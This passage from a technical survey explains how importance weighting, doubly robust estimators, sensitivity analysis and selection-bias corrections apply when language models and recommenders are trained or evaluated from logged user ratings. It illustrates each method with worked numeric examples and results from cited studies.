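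In language model training, clipping weights at a fixed cap also affects long answers more often than short ones, because weights spread out more as answers get longer. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that this distorts what the model learns, and widens the permitted range with the square root of the length. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), a uniform cap mostly affects improbable tokens and can turn the gradient well away from the direction on-policy data would give. Both papers study models that learn from automatic checks, but improbable tokens are also common in steered answers.

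Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows, as the A/B calculation did for each answer. This keeps the estimate within the range of the ratings, whereas V̂ can exceed 1 even if no rating does. It also means the numbers chosen for good and bad ratings don't matter. Without it, a developer who codes good as 0 and bad as −1 gives the best possible score to a model that never produces any logged answer.

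Self-normalising introduces a bias that Lawrence and Riezler put at the order of 1/n. The bias is negligible in a large log with moderate weights, but if a few rows dominate, the effective sample size matters more than n, and it may be only 5. The normalising sum also runs over the whole log, while neural networks learn from small batches. Lawrence and Riezler therefore recomputed the sum four times per pass through the data and used the slightly outdated value in between. This added about half a point of F1 in their simulation, but self-normalising alone didn't help with the nine users' feedback. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a thesis, builds on an equivalent method that subtracts a constant from the ratings and works in small batches.

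Most training methods for language models weight each token by its own ratio, r_t, instead of weighting the whole answer. This keeps the variance low, but each token's weight leaves out the ratios of the tokens before it. In the goldfish poem, this would reduce the weight of the words that start with g and leave most of the others at nearly full weight.

Zhang and colleagues propose weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to that point. They prove that this weight is unbiased for token-level training and varies less than the whole-answer weight. In tests on maths problems, their method beat two standard methods on average. The proof assumes a reward estimate that depends only on the text so far. A thumbs-up applies to the finished answer, so the developer would also need to estimate from a partial answer how users would rate the finished one.

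### YouTube's live tests

The problem is easier for recommender systems, because each recommendation is one choice with one probability. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) tested importance weights on YouTube. The training data came from several earlier recommenders, so a video could gain probability just because those systems had often shown it.

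In a simulation of this problem, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55. Without weights, training converges to a policy that picks each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log, so it picks the best item with probability 10/220, or less than 5%. With weights, the policy learns to pick the best item every time.

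YouTube couldn't record the logging probabilities, because the team didn't control all the recommenders and some of them made no random choices. Instead, the researchers trained a model to predict what the mixture of recommenders would show a given user, and used its predictions as denominators. They reported these results from live traffic:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
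| Adding importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adapting the weights to pages with several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | Not reported |

The rows have different baselines, so the effects can't be added. With the basic weights, the share of recommendations from outside the most popular videos nearly tripled, but people didn't watch longer. The larger gain came from adapting the method to a page of K videos. A video's chance of appearing among K draws is 1 − (1 − π)^K, the same formula as for a user who regenerates an answer. Training stops promoting a video once that chance is high. The last row is direct evidence that large weights can harm a real product. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to a few logged recommendations that happened to do well.

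These weights correct for the choices of earlier recommenders but not for a viewer's influence, because the viewing history counts as context in both the numerator and the denominator. That suits YouTube, which wants to recommend videos to people with the histories they have. Later recommenders have kept the approach. For example, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses estimated logging probabilities in the same way.

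### Correcting a reward model as the language model changes

In RLHF, the reward model's scores become less reliable as training moves the language model away from the answers that people compared. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this without collecting new labels. They train the language model for a while, then retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with the weight

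w = [π_new(y_w|x) · π_new(y_l|x)] / [π_old(y_w|x) · π_old(y_l|x)],

and repeat. Comparisons between answers that the current model would still write count the most.

In a test of the method on summaries, a larger reward model took the place of human judges. With a language model of 1 billion weights, summaries from standard RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. After three rounds of the corrected method, the figure was 73.6%. On a chatbot task, a model of 1.5 billion weights improved from 66.1% to 69.5%.

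The importance weights may not explain much of this. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 and limited them in another way. With these settings, no comparison can count more than 1.0023 times as much as normal, and one that has become a billion times less likely still counts about 98% as much as normal. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the model close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70% and 74%, with no clear trend.

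Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the difference between an old and a new model given the same prompt, so it doesn't address steering. It could if the denominator used the probabilities with the steering text and the numerator used those without it, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't test this. With weights so close to 1, the correction would hardly change the result.

### Fresh data have a weight of 1

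A developer can avoid large weights by always collecting new ratings from the current model, as Jackson and colleagues do for Cursor's Tab. The model being trained is then the same one that produced the logged answers, so π(y|x,s)/b(y|x,s) = 1 in every row.

In practice, the ratio may differ slightly from 1 even then. Fakoor and colleagues note that the software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities for the same text. When they used lower-precision numbers only for writing the answers, a standard training method made a model with 8 billion weights score lower on five benchmarks than it had before training, within 30 iterations.

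Fresh data remove the difference between an old and a new model, but users who steer still type different things from ordinary users. Suppose the developer in the A/B example replaces the log with 1,100 new conversations from the current model. If 100 users steer as before, the expected counts are the same, every row has a weight of 1, and B's pooled approval is again 58/70 = 0.83.

Repeated retraining limits the damage, because ordinary users rate B more often as it becomes more common. Suppose a learner keeps moving probability towards the answer with the higher pooled approval, while steered users still get B half the time. When B makes up 2% of the answers to the plain question, its pooled approval is 0.83, compared with 0.67 for A. At 10%, B's approval would be 0.60 and A's 0.66. The two rates are equal when B's share is about 6%, so it stays there, at three times its original level,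 even though ordinary users prefer A.

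## Does a doubly robust estimator fix what weighting leaves?

Inverse propensity weighting relies entirely on the ratings in the log, so a few rows with large weights can ruin the estimate. In the direct method, a developer instead fits a model of the ratings and uses it to predict how users would rate the target policy's answers. A doubly robust estimator combines the two by starting with the direct method's estimate and correcting it with weighted ratings from the log.

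### Why one correct part is enough

Write m̂(x,y) for the rating model's predicted approval of answer y to question x. The direct method's estimate is

V̂_DM = (1/n) · Σ m̂(x_i,π), where m̂(x,π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · m̂(x,y).

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so the developer samples some from π and averages their predicted ratings. RLHF works in much the same way, with the reward model as the rating model. As Dudík and colleagues point out, the developer usually fits the rating model without regard to π. The rating model may therefore be accurate for answers that are common in the log but inaccurate for those π would give.

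Their doubly robust estimator is

V̂_DR = (1/n) · Σ [m̂(x_i,π) + w_i · (f_i − m̂(x_i,y_i))], with w = π(y|x) / b̂(y|x,s).

Here b̂ is the developer's estimate of the propensity, which may be wrong. The difference f − m̂ is the rating model's error on an answer that a user rated. If the model predicts 0.83 and the user presses thumbs-down, the error is −0.83.

Now take the rows with one question x and steering text s, and let m(y,s) again be the true approval rate of y in that context. The deployed model produced y with the true probability b(y|x,s), so the expected value of one term in the sum is

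Σ_y π(y|x) · m̂(x,y) + Σ_y b(y|x,s) · [π(y|x) / b̂(y|x,s)] · [m(y,s) − m̂(x,y)].

Subtracting the true value, Σ_y π(y|x) · m(y,s), leaves the bias:

Σ_y π(y|x) · [1 − b(y|x,s)/b̂(y|x,s)] · [m̂(x,y) − m(y,s)].

The first bracket is zero if the propensities are right, and the second is zero if the rating model is right. Because the two are multiplied, getting either one right removes the bias. Small errors in both also cause little bias. Suppose every propensity is 10% too high and every predicted rating is 0.1 too high. The direct method is off by 0.1, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.009.

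The rating model is right in this sense only if it matches m(y,s) in every context. If users rate B differently when they asked for it, the model needs the steering text as an input.

### The estimate for answer B

Suppose the target policy always gives B, so its value is B's approval rate. In the log, 8 of the 20 ordinary users who rated B approved of it, as did all 50 steered users who rated it. Each ordinary row gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and each steered row gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2.

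A rating model fitted to the pooled log predicts 58/70 = 0.83 for everyone. It expects 16.6 approvals from the 20 ordinary users, which is 8.6 too many, and 41.4 from the 50 steered users, which is 8.6 too few. The correction is

[50 · (−8.6) + 2 · 8.6] / 1,100 = −0.37,

which brings the estimate down to 0.45.

If the developer instead estimates the propensity from the pooled log, it is 70/1,100 in every row. All 70 rows then have the same weight, the two errors cancel, and the estimate stays at 0.83. Other combinations give these results:

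| Rating model for B | Propensities | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 for everyone | Account for steering | 0.83 | −0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 for ordinary users, 1.00 for steered | Pooled | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 for everyone | Account for steering | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.83 for everyone | Pooled | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |

Either part of the estimator can correct for errors in the other, but the method fails when both ignore the steering text. The estimate also can't go below 0.45. In the third row, the developer starts with 0.40, the true rate among ordinary users, and the steered users' approvals push the estimate back up. As with weighting, whether 0.45 is right depends on why the steered users approved.

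### What the correction adds in practice

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a log by picking a label at random for every item and revealing only whether that label was correct. The direct method, with a simple linear model, was clearly biased, while weighting and the doubly robust estimator were not. The doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighting estimates, and classifiers trained with them made fewer errors than those trained with weighting alone.

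Those datasets had between 4 and 26 labels, all equally likely to be picked. With free text, the correction may add nothing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using answers from five language model set-ups and GPT-5 in place of a human rater. Its direct method generated new answers from each set-up and scored them with a cheaper judge model, calibrated on a small share of GPT-5's ratings. This method ranked pairs of set-ups correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the doubly robust estimator and 47% for weighting alone, which is about the same as guessing.

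The main cause was that the logged model seldom wrote the kind of answer the other set-ups typically gave. For set-ups that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of logged answers were of that kind. Extreme weights weren't the main cause, because the researchers had smoothed the weights until the effective sample size exceeded 80% of the log. The direct method failed on a different problem. The calibrated judge overrated the answers of a set-up designed to be unhelpful by 0.31, which the researchers found by getting GPT-5 ratings for a small sample of those answers.

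Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, prove more generally that when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction almost vanishes and the direct method's error remains. An occasional huge weight then also makes the estimate unstable. Their method instead converts each question and answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to logged answers that are close in meaning to the target model's. In one test, they used votes on other models to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred GPT-4's answers. The average error was 0.41 for weighting, 0.09 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.05 for their method. An unweighted correction also had an error of 0.09, so the weights contributed little. All of this assumes that a question and an answer together determine the rating, regardless of who asked.

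A developer can keep the weights manageable by evaluating a smaller decision than the choice of the whole text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats the chatbot's choice of tool and style in each turn as the action. Capping the weights at 50 then affected at most 0.29% of them. The pilot had only 23 sessions, so it is better evidence of whether the calculation is feasible than of which style users like.

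### From single ratings to comparisons

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, brought doubly robust estimation to preference tuning. Their goal is to find the model whose texts would get the best response if randomly chosen people read them. Ordinary data can mislead a developer about which model that is. In their example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings may fail to unlearn hate speech.

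Lin and colleagues therefore use experiments that randomly assign texts to readers. Their basic method, causal preference optimization, weights each reader's response by the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability of assignment. The doubly robust version adds a rating model, which the developer can train on ordinary data. They also show that using the rating model alone is mathematically equivalent to a common form of RLHF.

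One of their experiments used short texts about the Hong Kong protests. Readers had scored each text from 0 to 100 for how far it persuaded them that the United States should support the city. To imitate severe confounding, the researchers reversed the sign of every score in the rating model's training data. The RLHF-like method got significantly worse, while the doubly robust method improved slightly, an improvement the researchers can't explain. The doubly robust method's correction term still used the original scores from the randomised experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that randomised data can overcome a very bad rating model, but it doesn't show how the method performs without such data.

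With the correct scores, plain weighting beat the doubly robust method on this task, probably because readers' responses were hard to predict. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons and agreed only weakly with human judges, but the human judges agreed no better with one another.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the idea to comparisons and call their method doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). They estimate how often an answer from the target policy would beat one from the reference policy, the model that wrote the logged answers. Let ĝ(x,y,y′) be a preference model's estimate of the chance that y beats y′, and let z be 1 if y₁ won the logged comparison and 0 if y₂ did. Each comparison contributes

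ψ = ½ · [ĝ(x,π,y₁) + ĝ(x,π,y₂)] + ½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [z − ĝ(x,y₁,y₂)].

The first half is the direct method, where ĝ(x,π,y₁) is the average chance that an answer from π beats y₁. The second half is the correction, with w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x). Suppose the target policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to give y₁ and half as likely to give y₂, and the preference model gives y₁ a 60% chance of winning. If y₁ wins, the correction is ½ · 1.5 · 0.4 = 0.30. If y₁ loses, it is ½ · 1.5 · (−0.6) = −0.45. When both answers have the same weight, the correction is zero.

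DRPO then tunes the model to maximise the average of ψ minus a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues assume that both logged answers are drawn independently from one reference policy given the prompt, and that the weights are bounded above. Under these assumptions, the estimate converges to the true value if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. The Bradley-Terry model need not hold. If both the preference model and the reference policy become accurate fast enough as the data grow, no regular estimator has a smaller error in large samples.

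For the tuned model, Xu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most of the order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in the reference policy) · (error in the preference model),

where v measures how complex the set of possible policies is. Their corresponding limit for RLHF contains the reward model's error on its own, and the one for DPO contains the reference policy's error on its own. These are upper limits, so they suggest that DRPO is more robust without proving that it always does better.

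In a simulation with film reviews, the true chance of beating the reference policy was 68.1%. The researchers corrupted the preference model by replacing its output with random numbers, and the reference policy by using the model from before fine-tuning. The error in the estimated chance became small when one of the two was correct, but hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons when both were corrupted.

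They also tuned models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reference policy they knew was inaccurate. According to a GPT-4o judge, DRPO's summaries beat those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. On HH-RLHF, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat standard RLHF 57% of the time and was about level with DPO. The researchers clipped the weights during training for stability, so the theory doesn't cover exactly what they ran.

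### Are logged pairs two draws from one policy?

In user logs they often aren't. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. In Pick-a-Pic, one of the two images is often carried over because the user chose it in the previous comparison. When a user edits a draft, the user wrote the winning text. When a product pairs a regenerated answer with the one it replaced, the new answer exists only because the user was unhappy with the old one.

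If the developer counts the steering text s as part of the prompt, both answers can be proper draws from b(y|x,s), and DRPO estimates how the target policy would do on steered prompts. To estimate how the policy would do on the plain question, the developer would have to weight answers by π(y|x)/b(y|x,s). But each term of DRPO's correction weights only one answer of the pair and leaves the other as a steered answer, so the result would be the chance that an answer to the plain question beats an answer to a steered one. Comparing two answers to the plain question would require the product of both answers' weights, as in the reward-model correction of Ackermann and colleagues, and that product would vary even more than a single weight.

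### A trait that corrupts both parts

The proof that a doubly robust estimator needs only a correct rating model or correct propensities assumes no unmeasured confounding. Dudík and colleagues make this assumption by letting a rating depend only on the context and the action. Double robustness does not protect against a hidden confounder, because the same user trait distorts both the rating model and the propensities.

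Regeneration is the clearest example. In the earlier log with 1,000 ordinary users and 21 who redrew until they got B, 29 of the 41 ratings of B are approvals, so a perfectly fitted rating model predicts an approval rate of 29/41, or 0.71. The propensity is the same in every row, whether the developer uses the recorded 0.02 or estimates 41/1,021 from the log. Every rating therefore gets the same weight, and the model's weighted errors add up to zero. The correction is then zero and the estimate stays at 0.71, although the true rate among all 1,021 people is 0.41.

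Further modelling of this log wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both parts already fit it perfectly. Even a rating model from elsewhere that correctly predicted 0.41 wouldn't help, because the correction would treat the gap between 0.41 and the log's 0.71 as the model's error. With self-normalised weights, it would add 0.30 and return the estimate to 0.71.

The steered users in the A/B example also have a taste that affects both the answers they get and their ratings. The doubly robust estimate for the whole group was still right, because the log contained the steering text through which their taste affected the sampling, and the answer was random given that text. The problem arises when a trait affects the sampling through something the log omits, such as regeneration, dropped steering text or remembered facts.

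Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, state the general result that with hidden confounders, the data don't determine a policy's value, whether one uses weighting, a rating model or both. Their main example is hormone replacement therapy. In an observational study, women who took it had 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but in the parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because it led to a dangerous increase in the disease.

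### Bounding the answer when confounding is limited

A developer who can't remove hidden confounding can still work out how much a given amount of it could change the estimate. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kallus and Zhou use a model that Tan proposed in 2006. Let e be the share of users in one context who end up rating answer y, which the log shows. Let e(F) be that share among users who would give y the rating F, which the log can't show. The model assumes that

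1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] · [(1 − e(F)) / e(F)] ≤ Γ.

In words, users' hidden opinion of an answer can raise or lower their odds of getting it by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

In the regeneration example, the odds of rating B are 41 to 980, or 0.042. They are 29 to 392, or 0.074, among the 421 people who would approve of B, and 12 to 588, or 0.020, among the 600 who wouldn't. A similar calculation for A shows that Γ must be about 2.2 to cover both answers. The correct weight for each rating of B could then be anywhere from 11.9 to 53.6, where the usual formula gives 24.9. Giving every approval the smallest weight and every disapproval the largest produces the lowest estimate of B's approval rate, 0.35, and doing the opposite produces the highest, 0.92. For A, which nearly everyone rated, the range is only 0.69 to 0.71. The log's estimates of 0.71 for B and 0.70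 for A therefore don't support ranking B above A.

Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. If the baseline is the current model, their method would keep giving mostly A, since a switch to B might make things much worse. They prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, as long as Γ is large enough. In a test they built from the hormone therapy data, methods that ignored confounding learned harmful policies, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

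Their bounds are wider than necessary, according to *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), which credits Dorn and Guo with finding the tightest possible ones in 2022. In the example, the weights of the 41 ratings must add up to 1,021, the number of users, which narrows B's range to between 0.37 and 0.86. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct formula for the tightest bounds, avoiding the unstable optimisation that Kallus and Zhou's method needs. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same sensitivity model to long series of decisions, which are closer to a conversation than a single choice is.

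The developer can't determine Γ from the log. Hess and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or rules of thumb, and they define Γ by how strongly the hidden trait itself affects the sampling. Steering can be very strong by that measure. If the pipeline had dropped the steering text in the A/B example, the steered users' true odds of getting B would be 1, but the odds estimated from the log would be 0.07. Γ would have to be about 15, and even the tightest bounds for B would run from 0.10 to 0.98. Sensitivity analysis is therefore most useful when confounding is weak, and after strong steering it mainly shows that the matter can't be settled from the log.

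### Deliberate changes to the log

"Doubly robust" refers to robustness to errors in the two models, not to tampering with the data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested five estimators on simulated tasks that require a series of decisions: cancer treatment, HIV treatment, crossing a grid, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. Their imagined attacker knows the whole log, the target policy and the developer's method. The attacker slightly alters the recorded situations, but not the rewards, in the rows that most influence the estimate.

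The table gives the resulting errors as percentages of the original estimate, as 95% confidence intervals over ten runs:

| Estimator | Cancer | HIV | Grid | Pole | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.9–1.0 | 343–441 | 95–98 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weighting whole sequences, self-normalised | 0.7 | 0–0.1 | 0 | Under 0.1 | 100 |
| Weighting each step | 9–11 | 1–2 | 97–98 | Over 4 billion | 98–100 |
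| Weighting each step, self-normalised | 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0 | 47–99 |
| Doubly robust, self-normalised | 3–4 | 140–893 | 26–27 | 0 | Under 0.1 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many rows the attacker changed. The introduction gives 3–5%, but the setting printed with these results would mean all of them. In separate tests with 5% of the rows changed, the errors were still large on several tasks.

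The doubly robust estimator was among the more fragile estimators. Its rating model helps against honest mistakes, but an attacker can distort the estimate through that model as well as through the weights. Self-normalised weighting usually held up best, probably because normalising limits the influence of any single row, but it failed badly on the car task.

These tests used simple linear models, and the attacks were close to a worst case. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Chat users write the logged context, so they can alter the same kind of data, but they can't see the other rows or work out which ones matter most.

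## What if users also choose which answers to rate?

The worked examples so far mostly assumed that users rate every answer they see. In practice they ignore nearly all of them. A rating reaches the feedback log in two steps: the model samples an answer, and then the user decides whether to rate it. The probability of both is

b(y|x,s) · p(x,s,y,F).

The first factor is the logging policy. The second is the rating propensity of a user who would give answer y the rating F. Importance weights correct only for the first.

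The second factor causes bias when it depends on F. Suppose 1,000 people see an answer and 700 of them like it. Of the people who like it, 2% press thumbs-up, and of the 300 who don't, 10% press thumbs-down. The log then contains 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, so approval appears to be 14/44, or 32%, when it is really 70%. In general,

odds of approval in the log = true odds of approval · p₊/p₋,

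where p₊ and p₋ are the rating propensities of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Here the true odds are 7 to 3, and p₊/p₋ is 0.2. Low response alone does no harm. If both groups rated just 0.1% of the time, the log would be right on average, though the developer would have to wait longer for enough ratings.

If p₊/p₋ is the same for every answer, the answers' apparent approval rates are still in the correct order. An answer with a true approval rate of 40% would appear to have 12%, and would still rank below the one that appears to have 32%. But suppose the people who like the 40% answer are unusually keen to rate it, so that its p₊ is 10% and its p₋ is 2%. Its apparent approval would be 77%, and it would rank above the other answer.

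Statisticians distinguish three cases. Ratings are missing completely at random if every rating has the same chance of being missing. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the developer has recorded, such as the topic. They are missing not at random if the chance also depends on what the rating would have been, as in this example.

### Chosen songs and random songs

Recommender systems had this problem long before chatbots. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) studied LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced which songs the station played later. In 2006 the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the same listeners had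 already given to songs in the set during normal use.

The random songs got far fewer four- and five-star ratings. In about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both times, and the two ratings agreed well, so the listeners hadn't changed their minds.

The random songs also made it possible to calculate propensities. For five stars, the researchers took the share of all listener-song pairs that had a five-star rating in the log and divided it by the share of random songs that received five stars. From 400 listeners they obtained these figures:

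| Rating the listener would give | Probability that the log contains it |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to reach the log as a one-star opinion. A listener could normally rate a song only while the station was playing it, so this ratio reflects both which songs people heard and which of those they rated. A survey in the same study suggests that much of the gap comes from which songs people heard. In the survey, 78% of participants said they rate songs they hate "very often", compared with 94% for songs they love and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. If these answers are even roughly accurate, people seldom hear songs they hate but rate them almost as readily as songs they love.

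Marlin and colleagues then trained models on the chosen songs and tested them on the random ones. A model that ignored the selection was wrong by 1.21 stars on average, and one that used the propensities in the table was wrong by 0.71. A third model learned the propensities from the log, with the table's values as a prior. Its error was lower than the first model's but always well above the second's, and it tended to estimate almost every missing rating as a two.

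Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues turned the idea into a general training method in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). The learner divides its prediction error on each logged rating by that rating's propensity, then minimises the sum. With the propensities above, each two-star rating would count about 91 times and each five-star rating about 4 times.

On the Yahoo data, the researchers estimated the propensities using 5% of the random-song ratings. The mean squared error on the remaining random songs fell from 1.89 without weights to 0.99 with them. They also built a mock web shop in which 290 online workers looked for a coat to buy, then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Here they estimated propensities from recorded traits of the workers and coats, without any random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in other ways,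 but recorded traits probably explain only part of what people choose to look at.

Propensities don't have to be exact to be useful. In simulations with film ratings, Schnabel and colleagues found that weights based on poor estimates never did worse than no weights. In the example with 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, dissatisfied users were five times as likely to rate. A developer who guessed they were three times as likely would estimate approval at 58%, which is much closer to the true 70% than the raw 32% is.

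### Reward models trained on users' behaviour

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes training reward models on feedback from ordinary use instead of costly judgements from annotators under controlled conditions. The method weights ratings by the inverse of the rating propensity and also models errors in the ratings. The two problems are connected because weighting magnifies some errors. In the thumbs example, a thumbs-up has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and a thumbs-down has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so a dissatisfied user who presses the wrong button adds 50 approvals instead of 10 disapprovals.

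Some products record only positive signals, such as copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it, or may like it but have no reason to copy it. Meta's hearts have the same ambiguity. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, addresses this with a method called ImplicitRM.

ImplicitRM divides prompt-answer pairs into four hidden groups, according to whether the user likes the answer and whether the user is inclined to act. Only the first group produces a copy. Suppose the current estimates are that a user has a 70% chance of liking an answer and a 20% chance of being inclined to act. The groups then have these probabilities:

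| Group | Before seeing what the user did | If the user didn't copy the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likes it, inclined to act | 14% | 0% |
| Likes it, not inclined to act | 56% | 65% |
| Dislikes it, inclined to act | 6% | 7% |
| Dislikes it, not inclined to act | 24% | 28% |

Two small networks on top of a frozen language model produce the estimates. One gives m̂, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other gives t̂, the chance that the user is inclined to act. Training repeats the following steps:

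1. Calculate u, the probability that the user likes the answer given what they did. It is 1 if they copied the answer and m̂(1 − t̂)/(1 − m̂t̂) if they didn't.
2. Hold u fixed and adjust the first network to reduce the average of −[u · log m̂ + (1 − u) · log(1 − m̂)].
3. Adjust the second network in the same way, using the probability that the user was inclined to act.

The uncopied answer in the table therefore counts as 65% of a good example and 35% of a bad one, whereas a standard classifier would treat it as entirely bad. Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, the objective in step 2 is an unbiased estimate of the ideal objective, which would be computed from everyone's real opinion of every logged answer.

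That condition is hard to meet. In the example, 14% of users copy the answer, but the same share would copy it if 20% liked it and 70% were inclined to act. An uncopied answer would then have a 7% chance of having pleased the user, instead of 65%. Swapping the two networks, m̂ and t̂, also leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so something else, such as the starting values, must make the first network learn preferences and the second learn habits.

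In experiments, ImplicitRM still did better than the alternatives. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that a reward model explains, on three public datasets:

| Dataset | No correction | Doubly robust | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

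The doubly robust baseline sometimes did worse than no correction because it treated uncopied answers as bad. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to tune a chatbot with 7 billion weights. When the reward model was trained with ImplicitRM, another language model judged 93% of the chatbot's answers to a set of harmful requests to be safe, compared with 84% without correction.

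The datasets contain explicit ratings, so the researchers simulated the copying. According to the appendix, they made the tendency to copy depend only on whether the answer was good, then hid a random share of the good answers' copies, so every good answer had the same chance of a copy. The simulation doesn't reproduce the paper's main reason for the method, which is that users copy factual answers far more readily than casual conversation. The researchers also varied the share of good answers that users copied from 10% to 90%. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over no correction was about 0.65 at 10% and 0.10 at 90%. Hearts on Meta's chatbot are much rarer, so real logs may be far outside that range.

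### Estimating overall quality from a few ratings

A developer may just want to know what share of a model's answers are good. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), a study from Cisco, starts by sorting conversations into topics and weighting each topic by its share of traffic instead of its share of ratings. This removes the bias that arises when users rate some topics more often than others, but it doesn't help when dissatisfied users rate more often within a topic.

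Let m be the true approval rate in a topic. The log supplies two numbers:

share of answers with a rating = m · p₊ + (1 − m) · p₋

share of ratings that are positive = m · p₊ / [m · p₊ + (1 − m) · p₋]

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations fit equally well. For instance, all of the following would produce the log with 14 thumbs-up, 30 thumbs-down and 956 unrated answers:

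| True approval | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 70% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 30% |

More data would make the two shares more precise but wouldn't help us tell which row is right. Without further assumptions, we know from the log only that at least 14 of the 1,000 people liked the answer and at least 30 didn't, so approval could be anywhere from 1.4% to 97%.

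Morandi and Viswanathan fill the gap with priors, probability distributions that express what an analyst believes before looking at the data. Their informed model assumes that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. It makes no specific assumption about quality.

They tested it on UltraFeedback, counting an answer as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. Software grouped the prompts into 18 topics and discarded about half of them because they fitted none. In the simulation, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users rated more often by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a limit that the researchers changed between runs. The estimates missed the true quality, 62%, by these amounts:

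| Largest possible factor | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the raw average is off by 25 to 43 points, but the 25 looks like a misprint for 2.5. At a limit of 10, four statistical models without the outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them, which did little more than weight by topic, fitted the simulated ratings about as well as the informed model, even though its estimate was off by 26 points. A developer therefore can't choose the right model by checking how well each one fits the log.

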